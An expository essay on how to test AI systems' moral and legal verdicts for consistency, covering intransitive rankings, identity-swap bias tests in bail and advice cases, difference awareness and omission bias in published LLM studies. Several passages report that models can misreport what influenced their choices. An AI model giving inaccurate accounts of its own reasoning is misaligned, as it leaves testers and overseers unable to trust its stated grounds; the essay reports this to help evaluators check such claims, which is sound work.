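To many people, two years of slightly milder pain (B) seems worse than a year of torture (A), because the slight relief doesn't make up for twice the time. For the same reason, C seems worse than B, and so on down to Z, a very long time with a hangnail. Yet A seems worse than Z, because a year of torture seems worse than any amount of time with a hangnail.

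Someone who ranks the pains only by the last column avoids the cycle and judges Z about two million times as bad as A, while someone who ranks them only by intensity also avoids it and judges A the worst. The cycle appears when someone uses duration to compare pains of similar intensity, but uses intensity to compare pains that differ greatly in it.

Temkin (2014) thinks this way of judging may be correct. *Rethinking the Good* contrasts two accounts of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on the outcome itself, so comparing outcomes is like comparing numbers and can't produce a cycle. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can depend on what the outcome is compared with. For example, the length of the pain may matter a great deal when comparing A with B, but hardly at all when comparing A with Z.

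Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the argument resembles Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. If the steps in intensity keep shrinking, the series may never reach a mild pain. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, answers that the steps can all be the same size, as in the table, where 25 steps are enough. He adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many levels of pain.

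Another reply, from Voorhoeve's *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity*, is that a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making can explain the judgments. People who use this shortcut ignore a dimension on which two options are much alike and decide by the other. The small differences in intensity that they ignore at each step add up to the difference between torture and a hangnail.

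The judgments also become less convincing when we compare every outcome with A. B seems worse than A and Z seems better, so the outcomes must switch from seeming worse than A to seeming better somewhere in the series. Suppose the switch comes between M (4,096 years at intensity 44) and N (8,192 years at 41). Then M is worse than A, N is worse than M, and A is worse than N. Anyone who accepts this cycle has to explain why M is worse than a year of torture while N, which is worse than M, is better than one.

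Nebel shows that the spectrum judgments create a problem even for people who reject transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every outcome and supposes that this makes A neutral, neither good nor bad overall. D, with eight years of severe pain, is surely still bad. If each later outcome is worse than the one before, and anything worse than a bad outcome is bad, then Z is bad. But A seemed worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the supposition that it is neutral. Nebel concludes that at least one of the spectrum judgments is false. He tentatively compares the argument to the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap.

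Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the Essentially Comparative View, on its most plausible readings, is necessary for intransitivity but not sufficient. In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), Shelly Kagan agrees with Temkin that transitivity conflicts with other judgments many people are deeply committed to, but he mostly keeps transitivity. The dispute remains open, but it does little to justify a system that ranks three similar assaults in a cycle. Temkin's explanation requires different factors to matter for different pairs, and if the assaults differ only in how badly they injured the victim, the same factor decides every comparison.

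### A promise, a rescue and a quiet afternoon

Frances Kamm's example concerns what people may do rather than which outcome is better. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you pass a building where someone will die unless you intervene at great personal sacrifice. You may decline to attempt the rescue, because you aren't morally required to sacrifice that much. You may also break your promise in order to attempt it, but not just to sit on a bench.

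The three considerations therefore override one another in a circle. The rescue overrides the promise, the promise overrides your wish to do nothing, and that wish overrides the rescue because of the sacrifice the rescue would require. *Supererogation and Duty* (Kamm and Heyd, 2023) discusses when an act beyond duty may take precedence over a duty, and how this relates to the personal sacrifice involved.

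The usual reply is that the three options still have a consistent order from best to worst. Attempting the rescue is morally best, keeping the promise comes second and sitting on the bench comes last. Being allowed to do nothing rather than attempt the rescue doesn't make doing nothing better. Only the relation "is a morally permissible alternative to" fails to be transitive, and even that is disputed. Alfred Archer's *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem* offers a solution to the problem and examines two ways to justify giving up transitivity for this relation. It also discusses Dale Dorsey's proposal to reinterpret the intuitions behind the example.

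A chatbot that gives Kamm's three answers has therefore not contradicted itself. If the tester had asked which act in each pair was morally worse, the same three choices would have formed a cycle and probably been a mistake.

### Creditors in a circle

Law contains circular rankings that don't depend on disputed intuitions. Suppose a bankrupt company owes $60,000 to creditor A, $50,000 to B and $40,000 to C. Each has a lien on the company's machinery, meaning a right to be paid from its sale, and the sale brings in $100,000. A registered its lien first, then B, then C, so the law ranks A before B and B before C. But A signed an agreement to let C be paid first, which American commercial law generally permits (Christenfeld and Goodstein, *Circular Lien Priorities*, 2013). B didn't sign, so it keeps its place before C. A now ranks before B, B before C and C before A.

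| How the court breaks the circle | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregards the agreement (A, B, C) | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Disregards A's priority over B (B, C, A) | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Disregards B's priority over C (C, A, B) | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Pays C out of A's share | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Each of the first three solutions disregards one valid ranking. Under the first, C does not get what A promised. The second gives B an extra $10,000, and the third costs B its whole payment, because of an agreement that B never signed. In the fourth, the court sets aside the $60,000 that A would have received, pays C from it and gives A the rest. B receives what it would have received without the agreement. The court can do this because money is divisible, so it never has to put the three creditors in a single order.

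Lexplug's *Matter of Cliff's Ridge Skiing Corp* describes the same kind of problem in the bankruptcy of a Michigan ski company. Circles also arise without any agreement. In a Pennsylvania case on Justia, a creditor named Boenning ranked before another named McCoy, who ranked before two later creditors. But Boenning had failed to index a writ, so his lien had no force against later creditors who didn't know about the proceedings, and those two ranked before him. The fourth solution is harder to justify here, since nobody had agreed to give up a place. ABI's *Whos on First* warns that a court also risks creating circles when it treats a confirmed bankruptcy plan as fixing the order of the creditors who took part in it.

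The legal scholar Grant Gilmore wrote in 1961 that a judge faced with such a circle typically "paws the ground and roars with rage" (reprinted in Laboratorium's *With Judge and Bull*, 2013). Roderick Wood compares the methods courts use to break circles and finds that agreeing on the best one would reduce litigation but not fully solve the problem, because creditors can undermine that method by bargaining with one another afterward. He recommends designing priority rules so that circles seldom arise.

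Transitivity is the wrong relation to test for here. If a tester asks an AI system which creditor ranks first in each pair, the three right answers form a cycle, so a system whose answers don't form a cycle has at least one pair wrong.

### Law with several criteria

The legal scholar Leo Katz believes that such cycles occur throughout the law. In *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes* (2017), Katz and Sandroni prove that a legal system leads to cycles unless it meets extremely restrictive conditions. A second theorem shows why legal systems can hardly ever meet them.

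Ranking crimes by several criteria can produce a circle, as in this invented example. A burglar takes jewelry worth €4,000 from an occupied house. A fraudster reads a pensioner's mail and steals €30,000. An attacker punches a man and breaks his jaw, and the victim loses €8,000 in wages.

| Criterion | Worst | Second | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy | Burglary | Fraud | Punch |
| Financial loss | Fraud | Punch | Burglary |
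| Physical danger | Punch | Burglary | Fraud |

A court might call one offense worse than another if it is worse on at least two of three criteria: privacy, danger and financial loss. A burglary could then be worse than a fraud (on privacy and danger), the fraud worse than a punch (on privacy and loss), and the punch worse than the burglary (on loss and danger). This rule produces a cycle even though each criterion ranks the offenses consistently. The court could avoid the cycle by giving each offense points on every criterion and comparing the totals, since totals can't form a cycle. It would then have to weigh the criteria against each other, for example by deciding how much money lost is as bad as a broken jaw.

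Katz and Sandroni suggest that cycles help explain why people can exploit loopholes. In one of Katz's examples, the law forbids a man to kill an attacker if he can easily retreat, but allows it if he can't. Someone who wants to kill an enemy can therefore arrange for the enemy to attack him where he has no way out. Feddersen, Sandroni and Katz model a fully rational lawmaker whose penalties can deter some acts but not all, and find that even the best law can lead people to make cyclic choices, so a cycle doesn't always mean that lawmakers were careless.

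These results show that a body of law can produce cycles, but not that any particular cycle is legally correct. A vendor who cites Katz to defend a cycle still has to name the criteria and the rule that combines them.

### Votes on a court

The same circle can appear when several judges, instead of several criteria, rank the options. Suppose three appeal judges can uphold a conviction, order a new trial or dismiss the charge.

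| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Uphold | New trial | Dismiss |
| Second | New trial | Dismiss | Uphold |
| Third | Dismiss | Uphold | New trial |

By two votes to one, the court prefers upholding the conviction to ordering a new trial, a new trial to dismissing the charge, and dismissal to upholding. If it votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the appeal. The court dismisses the charge if it starts with upholding against a new trial, upholds the conviction if it starts with a new trial against dismissal, and orders a new trial if it starts with dismissal against upholding.

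The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of modest conditions. In *Ways of Criticizing the Court*, Easterbrook concludes from this theorem that critics can't demand consistent decisions from the US Supreme Court. Jeremy Waldron adds in *Five to four* that if cycles make majority rule incoherent in legislatures, they may do so in appeal courts too.

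Courts can limit the risk of cycles by voting on only two outcomes. Levmore, in *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities*, links this risk to appeal courts' common practice of requiring a majority for the outcome but not for the reasons. Cycles may also be rare. Polls on 253 elections in 59 countries contain evidence of only one, although a bench of three judges is very different from an electorate.

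Some AI systems decide by majority vote among several models or runs. Such a system can produce a cycle even if each model or run ranks the options consistently, so the tester has to record their verdicts separately.

### Asking for the ground of each comparison

A cycle that appears only in one presentation order, or only in some runs, is a fault, whatever reasons the system gives. If the cycle persists across orders and runs, the tester asks for the *ground* of each verdict, which is the fact that decided it and the rule that makes that fact count. The tester asks about each verdict in a separate conversation, as in an identity swap.

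| Grounds for the three verdicts | Example | How to treat the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The same criterion, applied to the same facts | "Greater financial loss" each time | A fault |
| Different criteria, with a rule that assigns each to its pair | Registration date for two pairs of creditors, an agreement for the third | Correct, if the rule is valid |
| Different criteria, without such a rule | Privacy, then loss, then danger | Unresolved until someone examines the criteria |

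A broad reason can hide a change of criterion. A system may give "greater harm" as the reason for all three verdicts on the burglary, the fraud and the punch, when the harm is lost privacy in one verdict and a broken jaw in another. The tester should ask which harm each verdict refers to before classifying the cycle.

In the unresolved cases, the tester can apply the reason given for each verdict to the other pairs. Suppose the system judges the punch worse than the burglary because of the physical danger. The punch was also more dangerous than the fraud, yet the system judged the fraud worse. It may answer that a loss of more than €20,000 outweighs a broken jaw. The tester can check this by lowering the loss to €10,000, which should reverse the verdict. If the system says only "that was a different comparison", it has not identified a relevant difference.

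Blandfort and colleagues found that models can misreport what influenced their choices, so stated grounds need this kind of check. If the model decided between the punch and the burglary based on danger, its verdict should change when the punch misses and nobody gets hurt. If it doesn't, the model probably relied on something else, and the tester should not accept the stated ground as a defense of the cycle.

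For sentencing, the tester can also ask how many months each offense deserves on its own. If the system answers 14 for the burglary, 12 for the fraud and 10 for the punch, it contradicts its verdict that the punch is worse than the burglary. Any three numbers would conflict with at least one of its comparisons, as long as a worse offense deserves a longer sentence. This holds even if Temkin is right about pain, because a court has to state its sentences in months.

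## Telling bias from legitimate sensitivity to context

When a system ranks three crimes in a circle, the tester can ask which fact decided each comparison and look for it in the case files. After an identity swap or a role reversal, the deciding fact may not be in the file. Suppose a system releases Peter Hansen but detains Yusuf Demir on otherwise identical bail files, much more often than random variation would explain. The vendor says that Demir probably has relatives abroad and could flee to them. The file doesn't mention any relatives, so if the model factored them in, it must have inferred them from his name. The tester has to find out whether that inference explains the gap, and then whether a court may rely on such an inference.

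### Finding the inferred fact

Before looking for reasons, the tester should check how far the verdict moved. *Framing Matters*, a study of how wording affects models' decisions, adds up the changes in the probabilities of all possible verdicts:

$$L_1 = \sum_{y} |p_{\text{before}}(y) - p_{\text{after}}(y)|.$$

With two possible verdicts, the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities is twice the change in either one. *Framing Matters* (2026) treats a sum of 0.3 or more as large, which corresponds to a change of 15 percentage points. A rise in the probability of detention from 49% to 51% flips a borderline verdict. A rise from 30% to 45% needs an explanation even though the verdict stays the same.

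The tester then lists what the model may have inferred from the name. One way is to ask it, in separate conversations, how likely each defendant is to have relatives abroad, own a passport or have a job waiting. The tester asks only for estimates because models often misreport what influenced their verdicts. If the model's estimate for relatives abroad is 60% for Demir and 10% for Hansen, the tester adds relatives abroad to the list.

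To see whether such a guess could produce the gap, let $q_g$ be the probability of relatives abroad that the model assumes for name $g$. Let $v_g(1)$ be the probability that it detains a man with that name if it knows he has such relatives, and $v_g(0)$ if it knows he has none. The probability of detention when the file is silent is then

$$P_g = q_g\,v_g(1) + (1-q_g)\,v_g(0).$$

Suppose the system detains 70% of defendants with relatives abroad and 30% of those without, whatever their names. Demir's probability of detention is $0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 54\%$, and Hansen's is $0.1 \times 70\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 34\%$. The guess about relatives alone produces a 20-point gap. If both files now state that the defendant has no relatives abroad, both probabilities should fall to 30%. If Demir's falls only to 38%, eight points have some other source. A language model may not calculate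 this way, but the formula shows what to expect if the vendor's explanation is right. The tester should also run a second pair in which both men have relatives abroad, since a system might treat the names alike in one situation and not in the other.

The added sentence must have the same wording and position in both files, and it must not be strong enough to decide the verdict by itself. If both files say that the defendant has bought a one-way ticket to another continent, the system will probably detain both men, and the gap will close whatever caused it. The tester should also run both files with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because any added text might change the gap.

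*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used a similar design to separate two possible causes of a changed verdict. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. The language of the story or the language in which the model reasoned could have caused the difference, so the researchers tested all four combinations. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of verdicts against the narrator by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. The separation isn't perfect, because the prompt for Chinese reasoning also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have had its own effect.

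If stating the fact closes the gap, the tester asks for the principle behind the verdict and applies it to a new pair that doesn't involve the swapped attribute. Suppose the system's stated principle is that defendants with close family abroad are more likely to flee. The new pair could be two men with names like Hansen's, one of whom has a sister in Canada. If the system recommends release equally strongly for both, it applies the principle only to people like Demir.

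| Result when both files state the fact | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The gap closes, and the law allows the inference | The system responded to evidence, and the original file lacked a fact that matters |
| The gap closes, but the law forbids the inference | A fault, even if the inference is usually right |
| The gap shrinks | The fact explains part of it, so the tester tries the next candidate |
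| The gap stays the same | The fact doesn't explain it |
| Both verdicts become nearly certain | Nothing, because neither had room to differ |

### Accurate inferences that the law forbids

Suppose court records showed that defendants with foreign-sounding names did miss their hearings slightly more often. The system's guess about Demir would then improve its predictions, but that wouldn't make the guess lawful. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), where an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but held that the employer had discriminated, since the law protects individuals and many women don't live longer than the average man.

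A tester therefore can't defend a gap just by showing that it matches a real difference between groups. But a court can usually ask Demir whether he has relatives abroad, because his answer is about him and not about people with similar names. If the system predicts less accurately when it isn't allowed to guess from names, the remedy is to put the missing fact in every file.

The rule also depends on who is deciding. A court may not assume that a man is dangerous because he is a man, but no statute forbids a friend from considering a man's sex when advising his girlfriend. A chatbot that gives relationship advice is closer to the friend, so someone testing it needs a moral argument, while someone testing a court system could cite a law.

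### A coercive partner

Si and colleagues found that men received more blame than women in intimate conflicts, by 23 percentage points on average. This gap may be defensible, because a man coercing his girlfriend and a woman coercing her boyfriend may differ in expected danger. A man who grips his partner's arm to stop her from leaving is usually stronger than she is, so she is more likely to get hurt.

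Danger can justify some differences between the answers, such as a stronger warning or more urgent advice that the partner should leave. It's a weaker reason for dividing the blame differently, because both narrators did the same thing without justification, and any blame the model takes off the woman may fall on the boyfriend she mistreated.

The results for each type of conflict allow a rough check. The table shows how much harsher the ten models were on men, on average.

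| Type of conflict | Full blame | Punitive words per answer | Severity (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor violence | 19.1 points | 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Financial control | 21.1 points | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| Emotional blackmail | 22.8 points | 3.5 | 0.34 |
| Career sabotage | 23.2 points | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| Privacy invasion | 26.0 points | 2.9 | 0.43 |

If physical danger caused the gap in blame, the gap should be largest for violence, but it is smallest there. The wording and severity ratings fit that explanation better, since both differ most for violence. Neither result is conclusive. The models may blame nearly everyone for violence, which would leave little room for a gap, and they may treat a man's snooping or control of money as an early sign of violence.

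A tester could settle more of this by stating how much danger the victim is in and making it the same in both versions. The facts to match are the partners' relative strength, any earlier violence or threats, access to weapons, injuries, who controls the money and the home, and whether the victim is afraid and able to leave. The narrator is the person who misbehaved, and a model might doubt a man's reassurances more than a woman's, so both versions could instead quote a counselor who has met the couple. The counselor would say that the partners are equally strong, that neither has ever hit or threatened anyone, and that the victim isn't afraid and could move out tomorrow. In a second pair, both versions would describe the same dangerous situation, with a frightened victim who has a sprained wrist.

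If the gap in blame then fell from 23 points to two or three, the models had mostly been using sex as a sign of danger. That might be tolerable in a chatbot that can't see the couple, although it could also ask whether anyone is afraid. If the gap stayed near 20 points in both pairs, danger wouldn't explain it. The verdicts might still rest on an assumption that a woman who coerces her boyfriend is reacting to earlier abuse, so the tester would add to both versions that the victim has never harmed the narrator. A tester can't rule out every inference, but if the gap remains after the obvious ones are ruled out, the most likely explanation is that the models apply different standards to men and women, and anyone who disagrees should have to identify the fact the tester missed.

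### An analyst's standing

Basu and Chakraborty classified the source of a claim as irrelevant before testing any model. In both versions of their stock-tip case, the company has revenue of $285 million, growth of 28% and a share price 42 times its earnings. The model recommends buying the stock when the tip comes from a JP Morgan analyst but only holding it when the tip comes from a blogger, and they count this difference as bias.

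A careful investor might make the same distinction. Suppose that half of all such shares turn out to be good investments. The analyst recommends 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, so a recommendation from her raises the probability that the share is good to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 60\%.$$

The blogger recommends good and bad shares equally often, so his recommendation leaves the probability that the share is good at 50%. An investor who buys whenever that probability exceeds 55% would buy if the analyst recommended the share, but not if the blogger did. The published figures are the same in both versions, but an analyst may know things that they don't show.

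The tester should therefore give both sources the same evidence of reliability. Both versions could state that an auditor has confirmed the figures, that the source has no stake in the company, and that 55 of its last 100 recommendations beat the market. If the verdict no longer depends on the source, the model had probably treated standing as evidence of reliability. If the model still recommends buying only when the source is JP Morgan, its verdict depends on the name itself.

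A more demanding version gives the blogger the better record, say 65 successes in 100 against the analyst's 50. A model that weighs evidence should now trust the blogger more, so still following the analyst would suggest deference to prestige. The same design works for expert witnesses, whose qualifications a court may properly consider. The tester would state how often each expert's past findings held up and then swap the experts' universities.

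The test didn't equalize the sources' reliability, so the high flip rate in finance shows that the source affects the models' answers, but not that this influence is unjustified. Comparing the models' reasons doesn't settle this either, because a model that rightly gives more weight to a more reliable source will also give different reasons when the source changes.

### When equal treatment is the error

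The absence of a gap between groups can also be suspicious. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has paid too little attention to cases where treating groups differently is correct. They call the ability to treat groups differently in such cases *difference awareness*. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups the same.

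Some of their examples come from US law, which generally forbids discrimination by religion, ethnicity or sex but has many exceptions. The military draft applies only to men. A synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Jews. A clothing store that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it must reasonably accommodate a hijab. In such cases the verdict should change when the identity is swapped, and a system that gives the same verdict on both versions fails.

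The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. In the other half, the right answer treats them alike. Let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes, and $W$ the number on which it distinguishes although it shouldn't. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+W}.$$

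A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on the first measure. A model that always distinguishes, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on the first but only 0.5 on the second. Random answers score about one third on both.

The test covered ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models were better at confining their distinctions to the right questions, but no better at recognizing differences. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it when told to be unbiased. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

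A vendor who improves a system's results on name swaps by telling it to ignore identity may therefore create errors that name swaps can't detect. These models are old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The legal set is also small, with 66 scenarios of each kind, each phrased about 15 ways, and it covers only US law as of the end of 2024.

Wang and colleagues separate four sets about facts, including the legal one, from four that depend on values. One of the value-based sets contains questions about whether society should make a greater effort to increase a group's share of an occupation. A model that answers "no additional effort for either group" loses points when the group is underrepresented, although many people hold that view on principle. The researchers acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept. Someone testing legal verdicts can use the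 factual sets as they are, but should treat the others as tests of agreement with a stated moral position.

### Consequences, suffering and family

Private moral dilemmas have no list of statutory exceptions, so people often disagree about which details should matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measures how much three kinds of detail change verdicts. Its test set, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which someone must decide whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One edited version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

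Each of 22 models judged every version 60 times, with three question formats and both orders of the options. In nearly all models, all three details made breaking the rule more likely, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shifts were about as large in models that usually followed the rules as in the others. Turning on reasoning for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B usually changed the result by less than two points.

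The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person judged only one version of each.

| Detail added | Open models | Closed models | People (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 11.1 points | 9.1 points | 8.3 points (4 to 13) |
| Suffering | 5.8 points | 7.7 points | 10.5 points (4 to 18) |
| Family | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 12.2 points (5 to 19) |

The models reacted most to consequences and least to family, while people showed the reverse order. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond to explicit arguments and people to feelings. But the intervals for people overlap so much that their order could easily be chance. The participants were also mostly young Europeans and were told to go with their gut feeling. The models' averages come from a larger set of 108 dilemmas.

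There is better evidence that models and people react to different dilemmas. For each model and kind of detail, the researchers calculated the correlation between the model's shifts and people's shifts across the 20 dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. Only six of the 66 correlations did, and chance alone would produce one or two.

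Whether these shifts are faults depends on what each sentence adds. The chance of preventing further crimes is a new reason to kill the gang leader, so a model that becomes more willing to do it is behaving sensibly. The screams are harder to classify. They may be evidence that the hostages are alive and in pain, which would make the rescue more urgent, or they may just make the same facts more vivid. A tester could state in both versions that the gang is hurting the hostages, once plainly and once vividly, so that any remaining difference would come from the style.

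The study also lacks a control for irrelevant edits. Random sensitivity to wording wouldn't shift nearly every model in the same direction, but one-sided additions might. The sentences about consequences and suffering add 10 to 12 words on average, all in favor of breaking the rule. A fair control would add an equally long and vivid sentence in favor of keeping it, such as one describing the leader's small daughter clinging to his leg.

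Favoring family can be either a bias or a duty. A father has a duty to feed his own child before a stranger's, and many people would blame him if he treated the children alike. A judge who gives her brother a shorter sentence is corrupt. The relationship can be equally close in both cases, but the father is using his own food, while the judge is using a power she holds on everyone's behalf.

It also matters who is harmed when someone favors a relative. If someone smuggles illegal medicine for his sick child, the harm may fall mostly on him. In the hostage case it falls on the gang leader, and the killer's family tie to the hostages doesn't weaken the leader's claim not to be killed. Even if a parent has a stronger duty to rescue, that duty doesn't obviously include a wider permission to kill, and a model that treats the two as equivalent needs a principle to connect them.

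The tester can separate duty from closeness by giving the narrator the same explicit duty in both versions. For example, he could be the legal guardian of an orphan he has just met in one version and of his own niece in the other. If the model protects both children equally, it was responding to the narrator's responsibility for a child, but if it still favors the niece, it was responding to the family tie itself. In another pair, the narrator is a nurse who decides which emergency patient sees a doctor first. Any preference for family should disappear in this pair, because she is not allowed to favor anyone. Some of the stronger models already seem to make this distinction, since they reacted to family mainly when it came with a clear duty of care. However, this observation comes from reading individual dilemmas rather than from a controlled comparison.

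Sauter and Schirmer point out that the right amount of sensitivity depends on how the system is used. A legal system may need to ignore details that a personal assistant should take into account. The tester therefore has to specify the decision-maker's role before deciding whether a shift toward family counts as a flip.

### Saying no to both

Another disputed detail is whether an outcome results from acting or from doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 mirrored dilemmas. In one, you have accidentally hit a deer with your car, and it lies suffering on the road. You are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, he waits for your word, and the question is whether you will have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. If you say no both times, the deer goes on suffering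 in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

The researchers count "no" to both as *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing whatever the outcome. "Yes" to both is the opposite bias. One "yes" and one "no" means the model favored the same outcome each time. Across eight models, the rate of "no" to both ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. In three families of open models, the larger version always had the lower rate. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17.9%) and Grok 4.3 (11.9%), had rates from 6.0% to 25.2%.

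A model that rarely says no to both can still be biased toward saying yes. Gemini 2.0 Flash said yes to both in 22.7% of the dilemmas, so it leaned toward acting by 16 points. The dilemmas are also unusually contested. The researchers had a model answer each one from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept only those where at least two viewpoints consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models said no to both in 30% of these dilemmas on average, compared with about 17% in a random sample from the full collection.

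Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Someone who accepts this can refuse both to bring about an outcome and to prevent it without contradiction. A vegetarian may refuse to order meat for a friend and also refuse to cancel the friend's own order. She thinks that she shouldn't bring about the killing of animals and that she has no duty to stop everyone else from doing so. For her, who acts is a relevant difference between the two versions, so the test relation "same outcome both times" doesn't apply. Lee and colleagues write that their measure doesn't imply that either acting or doing nothing is morally better.

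The defense that doing differs from allowing doesn't fit every dilemma. In the example used to show a model how to write the pairs, you have promised to repay a relative. In one version you have done nothing yet, and in the other you have scheduled a bank transfer that you could still cancel. Answering "no" both to sending the money and to canceling the transfer means breaking the promise in the first version and keeping it in the second. The defense can't excuse the first answer, because a promise to pay requires you to act. It also doesn't justify a model's verdicts if the model would let a scheduled operation go ahead but wouldn't schedule it for a patient in the same condition.

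In some of the pairs the narrator has also prepared the act, for example by drafting an email that will go out tomorrow. Letting the email go out looks more like doing harm than allowing it, just as a man who sets a trap can't say he merely failed to remove it. Even the deer case is doubtful, because the driver who would "allow" the deer's suffering also caused it. To be fair to defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing, a tester should report separate results for dilemmas in which somebody else starts the process and the narrator has no earlier duty to act.

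A simpler explanation is that some models favor the word "no", which in this test always means doing nothing. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a strong tendency to answer "no", and here the same model answered "no" to both questions in 17.9% of dilemmas and "yes" to both in 0.5%. The tester could check by asking whether you will let your friend go ahead, so that "yes" means doing nothing. A model that then answers "yes" favors inaction, while one that still answers "no" may just favor the word.

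### Four prompts against omission bias

Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions that might reduce omission bias. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, then decide | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
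| Give a tentative answer, imagine the reversed situation, then decide | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

All eight models answered "no" to both less often when they thought step by step. This also removed the average lean toward inaction, since "no" to both and "yes" to both became about equally common. But the models still favored different outcomes in 28% of the dilemmas, down from 36%. About half of the apparent improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with the other.

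Asking models to imagine the reversed situation, which seems the most natural remedy, made omission bias worse in every model. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 6.3% to 68.3%. The researchers suggest that this happened because the instruction also asked for a tentative answer, and a model that first says no then produces reasons to repeat that answer. Both instructions that asked for a tentative answer raised the average bias, which fits this explanation, but neither was tested without that step.

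The effect of stating a principle varied more across models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the rate of answering "no" to both rose from 49.1% to 89.6%. The average rate for the other seven models fell from 27.3% to 10.9%, almost the same as with step-by-step thinking.

This last instruction bears on the dispute about doing and allowing because it barred the model from stating its principle with any specific action verb from the question. If the question was about euthanizing the deer, the model couldn't easily answer that one shouldn't euthanize animals but needn't stop others from doing so. The instruction steered it toward a principle about outcomes, and a model that follows such a principle will favor the same outcome both times. The higher consistency may therefore come partly from ruling out the moral view that would have justified answering no to both questions. A neutral version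 would let the model state any principle, including one about who acts, and then check its verdicts in new dilemmas against that principle.

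## What an inconsistency shows when no verdict is correct

If a tester has ruled out random variation, inferred facts and legitimate reasons for a flip, the usual conclusion is that at least one of the two verdicts must be mistaken. This assumes that a right answer exists, even though it is unknown, as Fluri and colleagues state when they describe their method. The assumption is safe in chess, where every position is won, lost or drawn with best play. It can fail in law and morals, either because moral claims can't be true or false or because several verdicts are equally defensible.

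### Cases with several defensible verdicts

In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor (2004) considers court decisions that the applicable reasons don't settle. He imagines an armed robber for whom any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be appropriate. One court imposes 10 years, and another imposes 12 for a robbery that is the same in every relevant respect. Neither court has made a mistake. Marmor adds that they aren't incoherent either, because coherence requires them to apply reasons consistently, and the reasons here don't determine an exact sentence.

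Reasons can also fail to settle a verdict in other ways. A court may face a choice between a ruling that does more for the economy and one that does more for the environment, when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Or a moral concept may be vague. A teacher who slightly exaggerates a struggling student's talents to encourage him isn't dishonest, and one who exaggerates enormously is, but nobody can say exactly where dishonesty begins.

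In such cases a flip doesn't prove an error. For sentences, the tester can partly rescue the argument by comparing the gap with the width of the defensible range. Let the range run from $L$ to $U$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the system's two sentences for cases that differ in nothing relevant. Two defensible sentences can't be further apart than the ends of the range, so

$$|a - b| > U - L \;\Rightarrow\; \text{at least one of } a \text{ and } b \text{ is indefensible.}$$

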